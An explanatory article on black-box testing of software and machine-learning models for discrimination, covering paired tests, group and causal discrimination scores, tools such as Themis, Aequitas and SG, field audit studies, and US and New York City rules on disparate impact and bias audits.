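# Black-box testing of software and models for discriminatory behaviour

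## What is a black-box test for discrimination?

A black-box test for discrimination checks whether a computer program treats people differently because of a characteristic such as race, sex or age. The tester gives the program invented cases, changes the characteristic, and compares the outputs. "Black-box" means that the tester sees only the program's inputs and outputs, not its code, the data behind it or, for a machine-learning model, the internal numbers (weights) that training produced. The method grew out of software testing and out of field experiments in which social scientists sent matched applicants to landlords and employers.

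A bank might use a program that takes an applicant's income, savings, age and race and approves or denies a loan. A tester invents an applicant aged 35 with an income of $48,000 and savings of $6,000, enters her race as Black, and the program denies the loan. The tester then changes only her race, to white, and the program approves it. Since nothing else differed between the two runs, race changed the decision for this applicant. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) uses a loan program much like this one and describes the procedure as a causal experiment: the tester changes one input, holds the rest fixed and observes the output. A statistician who had only the bank's past decisions might find that Black applicants get fewer loans, but would have to work out how much of the gap came from income or savings.

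A changed answer for one applicant doesn't show how many others would see their answer change, or whether a programmer wrote a rule about race or a model picked up a pattern from old loan files. Some systems, including language models, can give different answers to the same input, so a single changed answer from them may be due to chance. An unchanged answer shows even less, because it means only that the change made no difference for that applicant.

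The *system under test* is the program, treated as a function from inputs to outputs. Its *input space* is the set of all inputs it accepts. If the bank sorts incomes into ten bands and savings into ten, and distinguishes two age groups and two races, the input space has 10 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 400 members, and a tester can try them all. Ten more fields with ten values each would raise the total to four trillion. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic that should not change the decision. People have to decide which attributes are protected before testing starts, because some distinctions are legitimate. As Galhotra and colleagues remark, a program that recognises cats should discriminate between cats and dogs. A *paired test* runs the system on two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, or in a signal of it such as a name, and compares the outputs. A *discriminatory input* is one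 whose output changes when only its protected attributes are changed; many papers call it an "individual discriminatory instance".

### The pair as its own oracle

Every software test needs a *test oracle*, a rule for deciding whether an output passes or fails. Such a rule is easy to write for a calculator but nearly impossible for a loan program, because nobody knows whether an invented applicant ought to get the loan. With a real applicant, the bank could wait some years and see whether she repaid, but only if it had approved the loan.

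In *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) count the oracle among the field's special difficulties. An ordinary oracle typically requires the output for a single input, whereas a fairness oracle requires outputs for different groups of people at once. This makes the paired test easier to judge, because the tester needs to know only that the two decisions should match, not which decision is right. Galhotra and colleagues write that the equivalence of the two outputs "is itself the oracle". A computer can therefore generate and judge tests without human supervision.

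Software engineers have a general name for this device. A *metamorphic relation* is a relation that should hold between the outputs for two related inputs, and testers use it when they do not know the correct output. Someone who has no idea what the sine of 1.3 is can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.3 and for π − 1.3. For the loan program, write *x* for the unprotected entries, *a* and *b* for two values of the protected attribute, and *S* for the system under test. The relation is then

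*S*(*x*, *a*) = *S*(*x*, *b*) for every *x* and every pair of values *a*, *b*.

If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, one *x* that breaks the equation is a counterexample, and no statistics are needed.

An oracle this simple misses a lot. A program that refuses everybody passes every paired test, and so does one that lends to exactly the wrong people without regard to race. When the two answers in a pair differ, the oracle doesn't show which one was wrong. Whether two outputs match is obvious only when they are yes-or-no answers. Galhotra and colleagues mention the travel site Orbitz, whose software led Apple users to higher-priced hotels. Somebody who knows about hotels has to decide how far two lists may differ before the difference matters. The researchers propose recording that judgement as a distance between outputs, from 0 to 1.

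### Individual fairness, group fairness and the law

*Individual fairness* is the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. Requiring the loan program to give the same answer to two applicants who differ only in race is a form of it. *Group fairness* concerns outcomes for whole groups. Under its simplest version, the loan program is fair if it approves Black and white applicants at the same rate.

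A program can give an applicant the same answer whatever her race and still approve races at different rates, and the reverse is also possible. *Software Fairness* (Brun and Meliou, 2018) shows this with loans. Suppose a program lends to everyone above a certain income and never reads the race field, but one race earns less on average. The program passes every paired test on race, yet the approval rates differ. If the bank then requires equal rates while still deciding by income, it must set a lower income threshold for one race, and the decision for an applicant whose income falls between the two thresholds will depend on her race. In the paper's other example, a program lends to the tall applicants of one race and the short applicants of another. The approval rates can be equal, even though changing any applicant's race would reverse the decision.

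A paired test on race detects discrimination in the tall-and-short program but not in the income rule. Income in that example is a *proxy*, an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Postcode is a more familiar proxy. Galhotra and colleagues describe a real case from 2016, in which Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery left out minority neighbourhoods. The software did not explicitly consider race, so a tester would have had no race input to change.

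American law draws a related distinction between *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) defines disparate treatment as intentionally harming someone because of race, sex, disability or another forbidden motive. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral policy disproportionately and unjustifiably harms a group, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court first accepted the disparate-impact theory in 1971, in a case about a power company whose job criteria disproportionately excluded Black applicants and were not significantly related to job performance.

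A test result does not by itself prove disparate impact or disparate treatment. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall, a rule that excludes far more women than men. The employer can defend the rule by showing that workers need to reach the shelves, but the applicants can still win by showing that step stools would do. A gap between groups is therefore only the first step in the argument. A split pair is good evidence that a decision depended on race, but disparate treatment requires intent, so someone would still have to connect the program's behaviour to the people who built or used it.

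The US government's position on disparate impact changed sharply in 2026. In April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its rules on credit discrimination and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to its web page on the rules, *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect on July 21, as the law firm Cooley noted in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Two non-profit organisations sued over it on October 29. Rouzer (2026) sets out their case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent them. In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), called the federal guidelines unconstitutional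 because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The opinion does not change the statute, and private plaintiffs can still bring such claims, as a lawyer points out in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. For tests of American credit software, the CFPB currently gives little weight to a gap in approval rates alone, but a different outcome for two applications that differ only in race is still relevant to conduct that the Act forbids.

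### Matched testers and matched CVs

Researchers ran paired tests on people long before anyone ran them on software. Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, trace the technique to British sociologists of the 1960s. In a study published in 1968, W. W. Daniel sent matched pairs of actors to apply for housing and jobs in England. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted the method on a large scale in the 1970s and continued to sponsor such studies for nearly four decades, according to Turner and James in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*. HUD says that its testers pose as home-seekers with equivalent social and economic characteristics, and that fair housing groups have used the same technique to investigate reported cases.

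Researchers have also tested car dealerships for discrimination. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes a study in which 38 testers bargained at about 150 dealerships, following a script and wearing similar clothes. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did.

Scripts and matching clothes do not remove every source of error. The sociologist Robin Ward objected as early as 1969 that testers who know the purpose of a study may, consciously or not, try to prove its point. Two testers also cannot ask for the same job at the same moment, and someone else may get the job in between. Riach and Rich report that British researchers therefore always sent the minority applicant first, so that a vacancy filled in the meantime could not inflate the discrimination they recorded.

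In 1969, Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke replaced the actors with written applications sent by post, which removed the need to control how applicants behaved in person. Two identical letters would have exposed the experiment, so the researchers varied the wording and layout while matching essentials such as qualifications and experience. They also alternated the letter styles between the groups.

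Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 fictitious CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received four CVs, two stronger and two weaker. Of the two CVs at each quality level, the researchers randomly gave one a name like Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones and the other a name like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.

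CVs with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for CVs with African-American-sounding names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points amounts to about 50% more callbacks for white-sounding names, about the increase expected from eight more years of experience. Stronger CVs raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American-sounding names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

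Bertrand and Mullainathan also counted results by advertisement. Employers called nobody in 83% of cases, favoured the white-sounding names in 8.4% and favoured the African-American-sounding names in 3.5%. A single case proves little, because the CVs sent to each employer differed in more than their names. An employer who called only Emily may have preferred her work history. (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the CVs as pairs identical except for the name, which simplifies the design.) Random assignment justifies comparing the two groups of 2,435 CVs, but not individual CVs. The study also measured callbacks, not job offers, and it used names to suggest race, a signal that some employers may not have noticed.

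### What changes when the subject is software

When testing a program, it is legitimate to compare just two applications. The tester can submit the same application twice, identical except for the characteristic being tested. Unless the system keeps some memory of earlier queries, neither the repetition nor the order of submission affects the result. The tester also has no actors to rehearse. If the two results differ, they show something definite about how the program treats that particular applicant, which an employer's response to four assorted CVs could not.

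Testers can also run far more tests on software than on employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan took most of a year to send fewer than 5,000 CVs, limited mainly by the number of new vacancies each week. A loan program can answer that many queries in minutes. Brun and Meliou stress this ability to get new data on demand, because a tester who suspects what triggers discrimination in a program can check immediately. With so many queries, testers can also realistically estimate the share of all possible applicants whose answer would change, which is one of several ways to measure discrimination.

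Testing a program can also cover less than the field experiments did. They tested real employers' whole decisions, whereas a program is often only one component of a decision. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe, automated systems rarely operate without any human judgement, and hiring involves sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. A CV-ranking program might pass every paired test even though the recruiter who reads its rankings discriminates.

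### Who tests from outside, and why

Some testers choose to work without seeing a system's internals, but most have no alternative. A regulator may want to check a product before it has the legal power to demand the code. Galhotra and colleagues consider a government that must decide whether sentencing software meets its nondiscrimination requirements before courts have to use it. A bank or employer that buys a decision program is responsible for the decisions but may be able to run the program without being able to see its code. Developers who build on a vendor's language model can often only send it text over a network and get text back, because the vendor keeps the weights, its main asset, on its own machines.

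Journalists and academics usually have the least access. According to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, they have studied online advertising by posing as users and by buying advertisements. In 2015, Amit Datta and colleagues created simulated users, set the gender on Google's ad settings page to male for some and female for others, and found that the "men" more often saw advertisements from a career-coaching agency promising large salaries. The experiment showed that the gender setting affected which advertisements users saw, but it could not show whether the agency had asked to target men or Google's own software had steered the advertisements towards them, because both would produce the same output.

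## How is the amount of discrimination measured?

A split pair shows that a program discriminates against somebody. How much it discriminates depends on what a bank or regulator decides to count. Galhotra and colleagues proposed two scores and built a tool, Themis, that estimates both by generating and running tests. One score compares the approval rates of groups. The other counts the applicants who would get a different answer if only their protected attributes changed.

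### Group scores and causal scores

The *group discrimination score* is the highest rate of favourable outputs for any group minus the lowest. If a program approves 23% of one race and 65% of another, its score for race is 42%. With three or more groups, the score depends only on the highest and lowest rates. A program that approves nine ethnic groups at the same rate and a tenth at a much lower rate can therefore get the same score as one whose ten rates are spread evenly between those two. Galhotra and colleagues suggest using the standard deviation of the rates instead, which would take every group into account.

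The *causal discrimination score* is the share of inputs that are discriminatory. To calculate it exactly, a tester would run each profile (a full set of unprotected entries, such as income and savings) with every value of the protected attribute, and count the profile if the outputs are not all the same. *Themis* (Angell, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), a paper on the tool's second version, defines the score as a share of profiles. This equals the share of inputs because every profile produces the same number of inputs.

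Suppose that a lender's form allows only ten profiles, all equally common, and two races:

| Profile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicant | approve | approve | approve | approve | deny | deny | deny |
| White applicant | deny | deny | approve | approve | approve | approve | deny |

The program approves each race on four profiles out of ten, so the group score is 0%. But it approves both races on only two profiles. On profiles 1, 2, 5 and 6 the decision depends on race, so the causal score is 40%. Two of these profiles favour one race and two favour the other, so the differences cancel out in the group score even though some applicants are refused because of their race.

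Angell and colleagues demonstrate their tool, Themis, on a small loan program with the same pattern. The program approves green and orange applicants who earn more than $50,000, and everyone else except those who earn between $50,000 and $100,000. Race therefore changes the decision in the bottom and middle income bands but not above $100,000. If the three bands are equally common, the exact causal score is two-thirds, and Themis estimated it at 66.9%. The group score for race is zero, since every race gets loans in two of the three bands. Themis also lists split pairs, such as an orange man who is approved and an otherwise identical blue applicant who is denied. A programmer can trace both runs through the code to find where they diverge.

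### When the group score can exceed the causal score

The loan program has a high causal score and a group score of zero. The reverse is impossible as long as all inputs count equally. Galhotra and colleagues prove this as a theorem, and a short argument is enough to see why. Take *N* profiles, and let *a* be the group with the highest approval rate and *b* the group with the lowest. Let *u* be the number of profiles that the program approves for *a* but not for *b*, and *v* the number that it approves for *b* but not for *a*. Profiles that it approves for both add the same amount to both rates, so

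group score = (*u* − *v*)/*N* ≤ (*u* + *v*)/*N* ≤ causal score.

The last step holds because the protected attribute changes the answer for every profile counted in *u* or *v*. With only two groups, the causal score is exactly (*u* + *v*)/*N*, so a tester who has both scores can work out how often the program favours each group.

The argument holds only if each group contains the same profiles in the same proportions, which is not true of groups of real people. A program that decides by income alone has a causal score of zero for age. But if 60 of a bank's 100 older applicants earn enough for a loan and only 30 of its 100 younger ones do, its group score for age is 30%.

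Galhotra and colleagues call either score *apparent discrimination* when the tester calculates it on only part of the input space, such as an existing test suite or inputs that follow an operational profile (the distribution of inputs the system receives in use). Restricting the inputs can create a group gap, as it does with age and income. It can also hide discrimination, if the program discriminates only against a kind of applicant who never applies to the bank.

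Under the paper's definition of the apparent causal score, each customer is compared only with others in the same list. In a list of real customers, few will have a counterpart who is identical except for race, so applying the definition literally would miss most of the discrimination. A tester who can query the program can avoid this problem by inventing the missing counterparts and running the program on them.

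Scores on the full input space also depend on a choice, because the way the form divides each field into values determines how much weight each value gets. In the small loan program, dividing the top income band, everything above $100,000, into ten narrower bands would give twelve equally weighted bands. Race matters in two of them, so the causal score would fall from 67% to 17%, even though the program hadn't changed. Weighting the bands by actual applicants would give a score of 80% if four in five applicants earned less than $100,000. A causal score is therefore hard to interpret without the *schema*, the list of fields and permitted values from which the tester generated the inputs.

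### How Themis estimates the scores

Most programs have too many possible inputs to run them all, so Themis estimates the scores from randomly chosen inputs. The user supplies the program, the schema, the attributes to test and the desired precision. Themis estimates the causal score as follows.

1. Themis picks a random value for every field, which makes one complete applicant, and runs the program.
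2. It runs the same applicant with the other combinations of protected values, stopping as soon as one output differs from the first.
3. If it finds a difference, it counts the applicant as a discriminatory input and updates the share found so far.
4. It repeats these steps until the estimate is as precise as the user asked.

To compute the group score, Themis fixes one group, fills the other fields at random and records the share of approvals. It does this for every group and subtracts the lowest share from the highest. Many inputs are useful for both scores, or for more than one protected attribute, so Themis stores each output and reuses it instead of running the program again. Angell and colleagues call this *caching*.

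Themis can also search for every set of attributes whose discrimination score exceeds a given threshold, including sets the user did not think to ask about. The number of possible sets grows quickly, from 8,191 for 13 attributes to more than a million for 20. Themis starts with single attributes and moves on to larger sets. Once a set exceeds the threshold, Themis skips every larger set that contains it, a step known as *pruning*.

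Skipping them is safe because adding an attribute to a set can never lower either score. If changing an applicant's sex reverses the decision, a tester who may change both sex and race can still reverse it by changing sex alone, so every applicant who counted before still counts. For the group score, suppose men have the highest approval rate and women the lowest, and the tester then splits both groups by race. The rate for men is an average of the rates for men of each race, so at least one of those subgroups has a rate at least as high as that of men overall. Likewise, at least one subgroup of women has a rate no higher than that of women overall. The gap between the highest and lowest rates therefore can't shrink.

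This guarantee strictly holds only for exact scores. If chance pushes an estimate over the threshold, Themis will skip larger sets that it should have tested. It also doesn't score the sets it skips, so a user learns which small sets cross the threshold but not how high the larger sets score.

With a threshold of 75%, Galhotra and colleagues found that pruning cut the number of tests by an average factor of 2,849 for the group score and 148 for the causal score. A few very large reductions account for most of these averages. For one system the number of tests fell from 7,033,150 to 672, and for another only from 7,730,120 to 6,600,462. The geometric means, which extreme values affect less, are 151 and 26. Pruning works best on programs that discriminate heavily, because small sets of attributes then cross the threshold early. Lowering the threshold also makes pruning more effective. One decision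 tree took 3,413 tests at a threshold of 70% and only ten at 60%.

### What the scores showed in practice

Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 versions of eight decision systems. Some versions predicted whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000, and others whether a person in a German dataset had good credit. Eight versions used standard machine-learning methods with no attempt at fairness. The other twelve came from four research systems whose designers had tried to remove discrimination by race or gender, for example by constraining what the model could learn or by altering its training data.

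One of these was a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of questions about the input. The method used to build it penalises questions that reveal the protected attribute, in this case gender. On census data, the tree had a group score for gender of 0.52% but a causal score of 11.27%. Since the data record only two genders, the two scores together imply that the tree favoured one gender on about 5.9% of profiles and the other on about 5.4%. It achieved the form of group fairness its designers had aimed for, largely because the two kinds of unequal treatment cancelled out.

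The same tree had a causal score of 38.40% for race. Its group score for race, 36.55%, would have revealed the discrimination just as well, but only if someone had thought to calculate it. A different system, adjusted to be fair on race, had a group score of 35.20% for gender. Apart from logistic regression, the standard methods generally discriminated less than the systems designed for fairness. Combinations of attributes could produce much higher scores than single attributes, up to 98.1% for country and race together.

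These figures describe research models, not products lenders were using. Galhotra and colleagues had to rebuild the decision-tree system because the original code was unavailable, but they checked that their version reproduced its published results. Random entries also produce some applicants who are unlikely to exist, such as a husband recorded as female, and these count as much as realistic applicants. The 11.27% is a share of possible inputs, and the share of actual people affected could be higher or lower.

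Some of the smaller differences in the results are due to sampling error. For a logistic regression adjusted to be fair on race, the group score for gender is 8.90% and the causal score is 7.20%. The theorem rules out a group score higher than the causal score when both are exact, so at least one of these must be off because Themis estimated it from a sample. Subtracting the lowest estimated rate from the highest also tends to exaggerate a small gap, since chance will usually raise one group's estimate and lower another's. In the pruning experiment, the researchers accepted an error of five percentage points. If the main results are about as precise, a difference of a point or two between systems means little, but the difference between 0.52% and 11.27% is too large to dismiss as sampling error.

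### Outputs that are not yes or no

The definitions so far assume that the program approves or denies. Many programs instead return a credit limit, a probability or a ranked list. A tester can turn these into yes-or-no answers by choosing a cutoff, such as a limit of $5,000, but the measure will then miss an applicant whose limit falls from $20,000 to $6,000 when the tester changes her race.

Galhotra and colleagues propose measuring the distance between outputs. The tester can then count a pair as split only when the distance exceeds a threshold, or add up the distances so that larger differences weigh more. This choice can change whether a program is found to discriminate. Suppose one program gives one Black applicant in ten a limit $5,000 below that of her white double and gives the rest the same limits as their doubles, while another gives every Black applicant $500 less. The average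 gap is $500 for both programs, but with a threshold of $1,000, the causal score is 10% for the first and zero for the second.

The causal score does not measure how widely an applicant's results vary. If race, sex and age together have 90 possible combinations, it counts an applicant once whether her 90 variants receive two different results or twenty. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of this variation. The tester holds the unprotected entries fixed, runs all the protected combinations, and sorts the outputs into groups whose members are nearly the same, for instance by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. The number of groups is *k*. An ordinary split pair has *k* = 2. In the paper's loan example, ten applicants with almost the same qualifications received approval probabilities in ten different groups, so *k* =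 10.

On a neural network trained on census data with 90 protected combinations, the search tool HyFair found inputs with *k* as high as 19. Of 2,245 discriminatory inputs, an average of only 3.8 reached that maximum. HyFair uses the network's weights to guide its search, but calculating *k* for a given applicant requires only the network's outputs.

The measure is useful for deciding which of several thousand discriminatory inputs to investigate first. It is less useful as a summary of a whole system, because the highest *k* describes the worst case and not how many people come close to it. The measure also depends on the width of the intervals, and two almost equal outputs fall into different groups if they are on either side of a boundary. For a program that only approves or denies, *k* cannot exceed 2.

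The simplest way to compare whole groups on a numerical output is to take the difference between their average predictions. In any sample, the averages will differ a little by chance, so the tester has to judge whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) presents a statistical test for this, designed for regression models, which predict numbers. The Wasserstein distance between two sets of data is, roughly, the least movement that turns one into the other. The test measures the least change to the unprotected features of people in the sample, such as income or study time, that would give the two groups the same average prediction, with everyone staying in their original group.

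For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the test statistic reduces to

*T* = *p*₀*p*₁(*m*₁ − *m*₀)² / ‖*ρ*‖²,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the two groups' shares of the sample, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are their average predictions, and ‖*ρ*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. *T* is zero when the averages are equal. Larger weights make it smaller, because a slight change in people's features would then be enough to close the gap. If the model is fair in this sense, *T* multiplied by the sample size follows a known distribution in large samples, which tells the tester how surprising the observed value is. For other models the calculation needs to know how steeply the prediction changes with each feature. A black-box tester can approximate that by nudging the inputs slightly and running the model again.

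The usual alternative is a permutation test, in which the tester repeatedly shuffles the group labels and counts how often a random split produces a gap as large as the observed one. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the new test raised fewer false alarms and took about 2.7 seconds, compared with 36 for the permutation test. The permutation test was slightly better at detecting real gaps in small samples.

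The researchers also trained six models to predict the final grades of Portuguese secondary-school students, on a scale from 0 to 20. All six showed a statistically significant gap between girls and boys for grades in Portuguese, and five of them predicted higher grades for girls on average. None showed a significant gap for mathematics. No model received gender as an input, so all six would have passed a paired test on gender. A statistically significant gap can also be small: one was 0.07 of a grade point. When the researchers applied the test to a model of Boston house prices, they found "unfairness" between more and less polluted areas, a word they say they use only in its statistical sense. Few people would object to a model that predicts lower prices where the air is dirty.

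### The ratios that New York City requires

Group measures are also the ones written into law. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers who use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion to have a "bias audit" by an independent auditor, including a test for disparate impact. The audit must be no more than a year old, and employers must publish a summary of the results.

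The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the *impact ratio* for a category of candidates as its selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected category. In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

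A group score for the same example would be one percentage point. Ratios and differences can give very different impressions when selection is rare. A tool that selects 2% of men and 1% of women also has a group score of one point, but its impact ratio of 0.5 shows more clearly that men are twice as likely to be selected. However, the ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The same tool rejects 98% of men and 99% of women, so the ratio of rejection rates is 0.99.

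If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample. This makes scores on any scale comparable, but it doesn't account for how far from the median each person is. The rule's example is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, because 25% of them score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so the 25% is three people, and two more high scores would have raised their ratio to 0.56. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data but must still publish its size and its selection or scoring rate.

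The calculation normally uses records of real candidates the tool has assessed. In Galhotra and colleagues' terms, it is an apparent group measure, and it can miss the same discrimination as the group score. The ten-profile lender in the table above would get a perfect ratio of 1.00. A low ratio also does not show that the tool responds to race or sex. One comment in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit equates bias with differences between groups and leaves out whether the scores are valid, meaning whether they measure what they are meant to measure.

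An employer may use test data instead when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), does not define statistical significance. Its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from, so they could include generated applicants. Auditors may not guess candidates' race or sex from other information, so the ratios leave out people who did not state them. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows a large gap can keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

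New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023, but not well. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) now requires a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees. In November, the law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) that the department enforcing Local Law 144 has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decision-making. It advised them to draw up an inventory of any such tools they use.

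## How do guided methods find discriminatory inputs?

Guided methods use the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones, which lets them collect discriminatory inputs faster than the random sampling that Themis uses. Random sampling is a sound way to estimate the causal discrimination score, but it is a slow way to collect examples when few inputs are discriminatory. For one of the income models described below, random testing found that 0.18% of inputs were discriminatory. At that rate, a tester has to try about 556 applicants for each example. Testing 1,700 random applicants gives a 95% chance of finding at least one example, but collecting 1,000 would take more than half a million tests. A developer may want that many to work out what they have in common or to retrain the model on them.

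### Searching near a known example

Suppose a lender's program approves white applicants who earn at least $45,000 and Black applicants who earn at least $50,000. An applicant who earns $47,000 is a discriminatory input, and so are otherwise identical applicants who earn $46,000 and $48,000. All three incomes fall between the two thresholds, so a tester who has found one such input can find others by changing the income slightly.

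Machine-learning models have more complicated boundaries, but the same reasoning often works because of *robustness*, the tendency of a model's output to change little when its input changes little. If a model gives different decisions for the Black and white versions of an applicant, and a small change to both versions alters neither decision, the pair still shows discrimination. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) describes Aequitas, a tool built on this assumption. The assumption is weaker for categorical attributes. Adding 1 to an occupation code, for example, may turn a nurse into a farmer, which is not a small change.

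Aequitas searches in two stages, one global and one local.

1. In the global stage, Aequitas tests random applicants much as Themis does and keeps each discriminatory input it finds as a starting point.
2. In the local stage, it takes a starting point, chooses one unprotected attribute and adds or subtracts 1.
3. It runs the changed applicant with every combination of protected values and records a discriminatory input if the outputs differ.
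4. It makes the next change to the applicant it has just changed, so the search moves away from the starting point one step at a time. After a fixed number of steps it goes on to the next starting point.

The tool has three variants, which differ in how they choose the local steps. The random variant is equally likely to pick any unprotected attribute, and equally likely to increase or decrease it. The semi-directed variant adjusts the chance of each direction based on earlier results. If subtracting 1 from savings produces a discriminatory input, or adding 1 fails to, the chance of subtracting from savings next time rises by a small fixed amount (0.001 in the experiments). The opposite results lower it by the same amount. The fully directed variant also makes an attribute more likely to be chosen again each time changing it produces a discriminatory input. With ten unprotected attributes,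 one success raises an attribute's chance from 10% to only about 10.09%, so a preference takes hundreds of successes to build up. Udeshi and colleagues warn that larger adjustments could make the search overshoot and never explore some discriminatory regions.

Aequitas was tested on six models trained on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute. One was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin, and another was a version of the SVM that other researchers had designed to be fair. The random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, and the ensemble combines a random forest with a decision tree. The table gives the percentage of tested inputs that were discriminatory.

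| Model | Random testing | Aequitas, random | Aequitas, semi-directed | Aequitas, fully directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.45 | 39.40 | 65.20 | 70.32 |
| SVM | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| Neural network | 0.35 | 2.15 | 2.39 | 2.90 |
| Random forest | 8.34 | 18.31 | 21.72 | 34.98 |
| Decision tree | 0.49 | 2.33 | 2.89 | 6.65 |
| Ensemble | 8.23 | 22.34 | 36.08 | 37.90 |

Searching near known examples helped with every model, even without adjusting the probabilities. Random testing took 6,157 seconds to produce 10,000 discriminatory inputs for the neural network, while fully directed search took 208 seconds.

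The 70.32% figure for the fair SVM is the success rate among inputs that Aequitas chose because they were close to known examples. Udeshi and colleagues used separate random samples to estimate that 3.86% of the whole input space was discriminatory for this model.

The success rates of guided searches cannot rank models by how much they discriminate. Directed search has twice the success rate on the fair SVM that it has on the random forest, but the random forest's estimated share of discriminatory inputs is 8.84%, more than twice the fair SVM's. This is probably because the fair SVM's discriminatory inputs lie together in large regions, which a search seldom leaves once inside. A guided search's success rate therefore depends on how discriminatory inputs are arranged as well as how many there are, and only random sampling can estimate the causal discrimination score.

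### Building a substitute for the system

Local search still depends on chance for its starting points. Another approach is to build a simple model that imitates the system and use it to decide where to look for discriminatory inputs.

The first method of this kind uses ideas from *symbolic execution*, a technique for reaching parts of a program that random inputs miss. A testing tool runs the program on one input and records the conditions that determined its path, such as income above $40,000 and savings below $5,000. It then reverses one condition and passes the new list to a constraint solver, software that finds values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver returns an input that should take a different path through the program.

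This normally requires the code, and a neural network has no readable branches even when the code is available. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem with a method usually known as SG. The published version is *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models* (2019). SG uses LIME, a tool that explains a single decision by varying the input slightly, querying the system and fitting a simple model to the answers. In SG the simple model is a decision tree. SG treats each path through the tree, which is a list of conditions, as if it were a path through a program.

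Until SG finds a discriminatory input, it reverses conditions in which the tree has high confidence, because this is likely to lead to inputs that the system handles differently. After finding one, it switches to a form of local search. It reverses a low-confidence condition on an unprotected attribute and keeps the rest, because the system may then treat the new applicant like the old one.

Agarwal and colleagues compared SG with Themis on 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with a limit of about 1,000 tests for each. On average, 30.3% of SG's tests found discrimination, compared with 6.4% for Themis. Local search near known examples produced 3,575 of SG's 3,638 discriminatory inputs. Another 59 were starting records from the training data, and only four came from the search for new paths, partly because SG tries new paths only when it has nothing more promising to test.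 On a fraud-detection dataset, SG found no discriminatory inputs, so local search never began, while Themis found three.

SG builds a new tree around each input. The tools fairCheck and MLCheck instead use a substitute, or *surrogate*, for the whole system. The tester queries the system on many inputs and trains the surrogate, a readable model such as a decision tree, on the answers. A constraint solver then searches for two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute and receive different answers from the surrogate. Because the surrogate may be wrong, the tester has to run the pair on the real system. If the real answers match, the tester can add the pair and those answers to the surrogate's training data and run the solver again.

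The fairCheck paper, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models*, provides a language for specifying different fairness requirements and reports that the method was more effective than existing techniques on several benchmark models. Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021) generalised the approach in *MLCheck*, which lets users specify other properties to test. For instance, a lender might require that a higher income never turns an approval into a denial.

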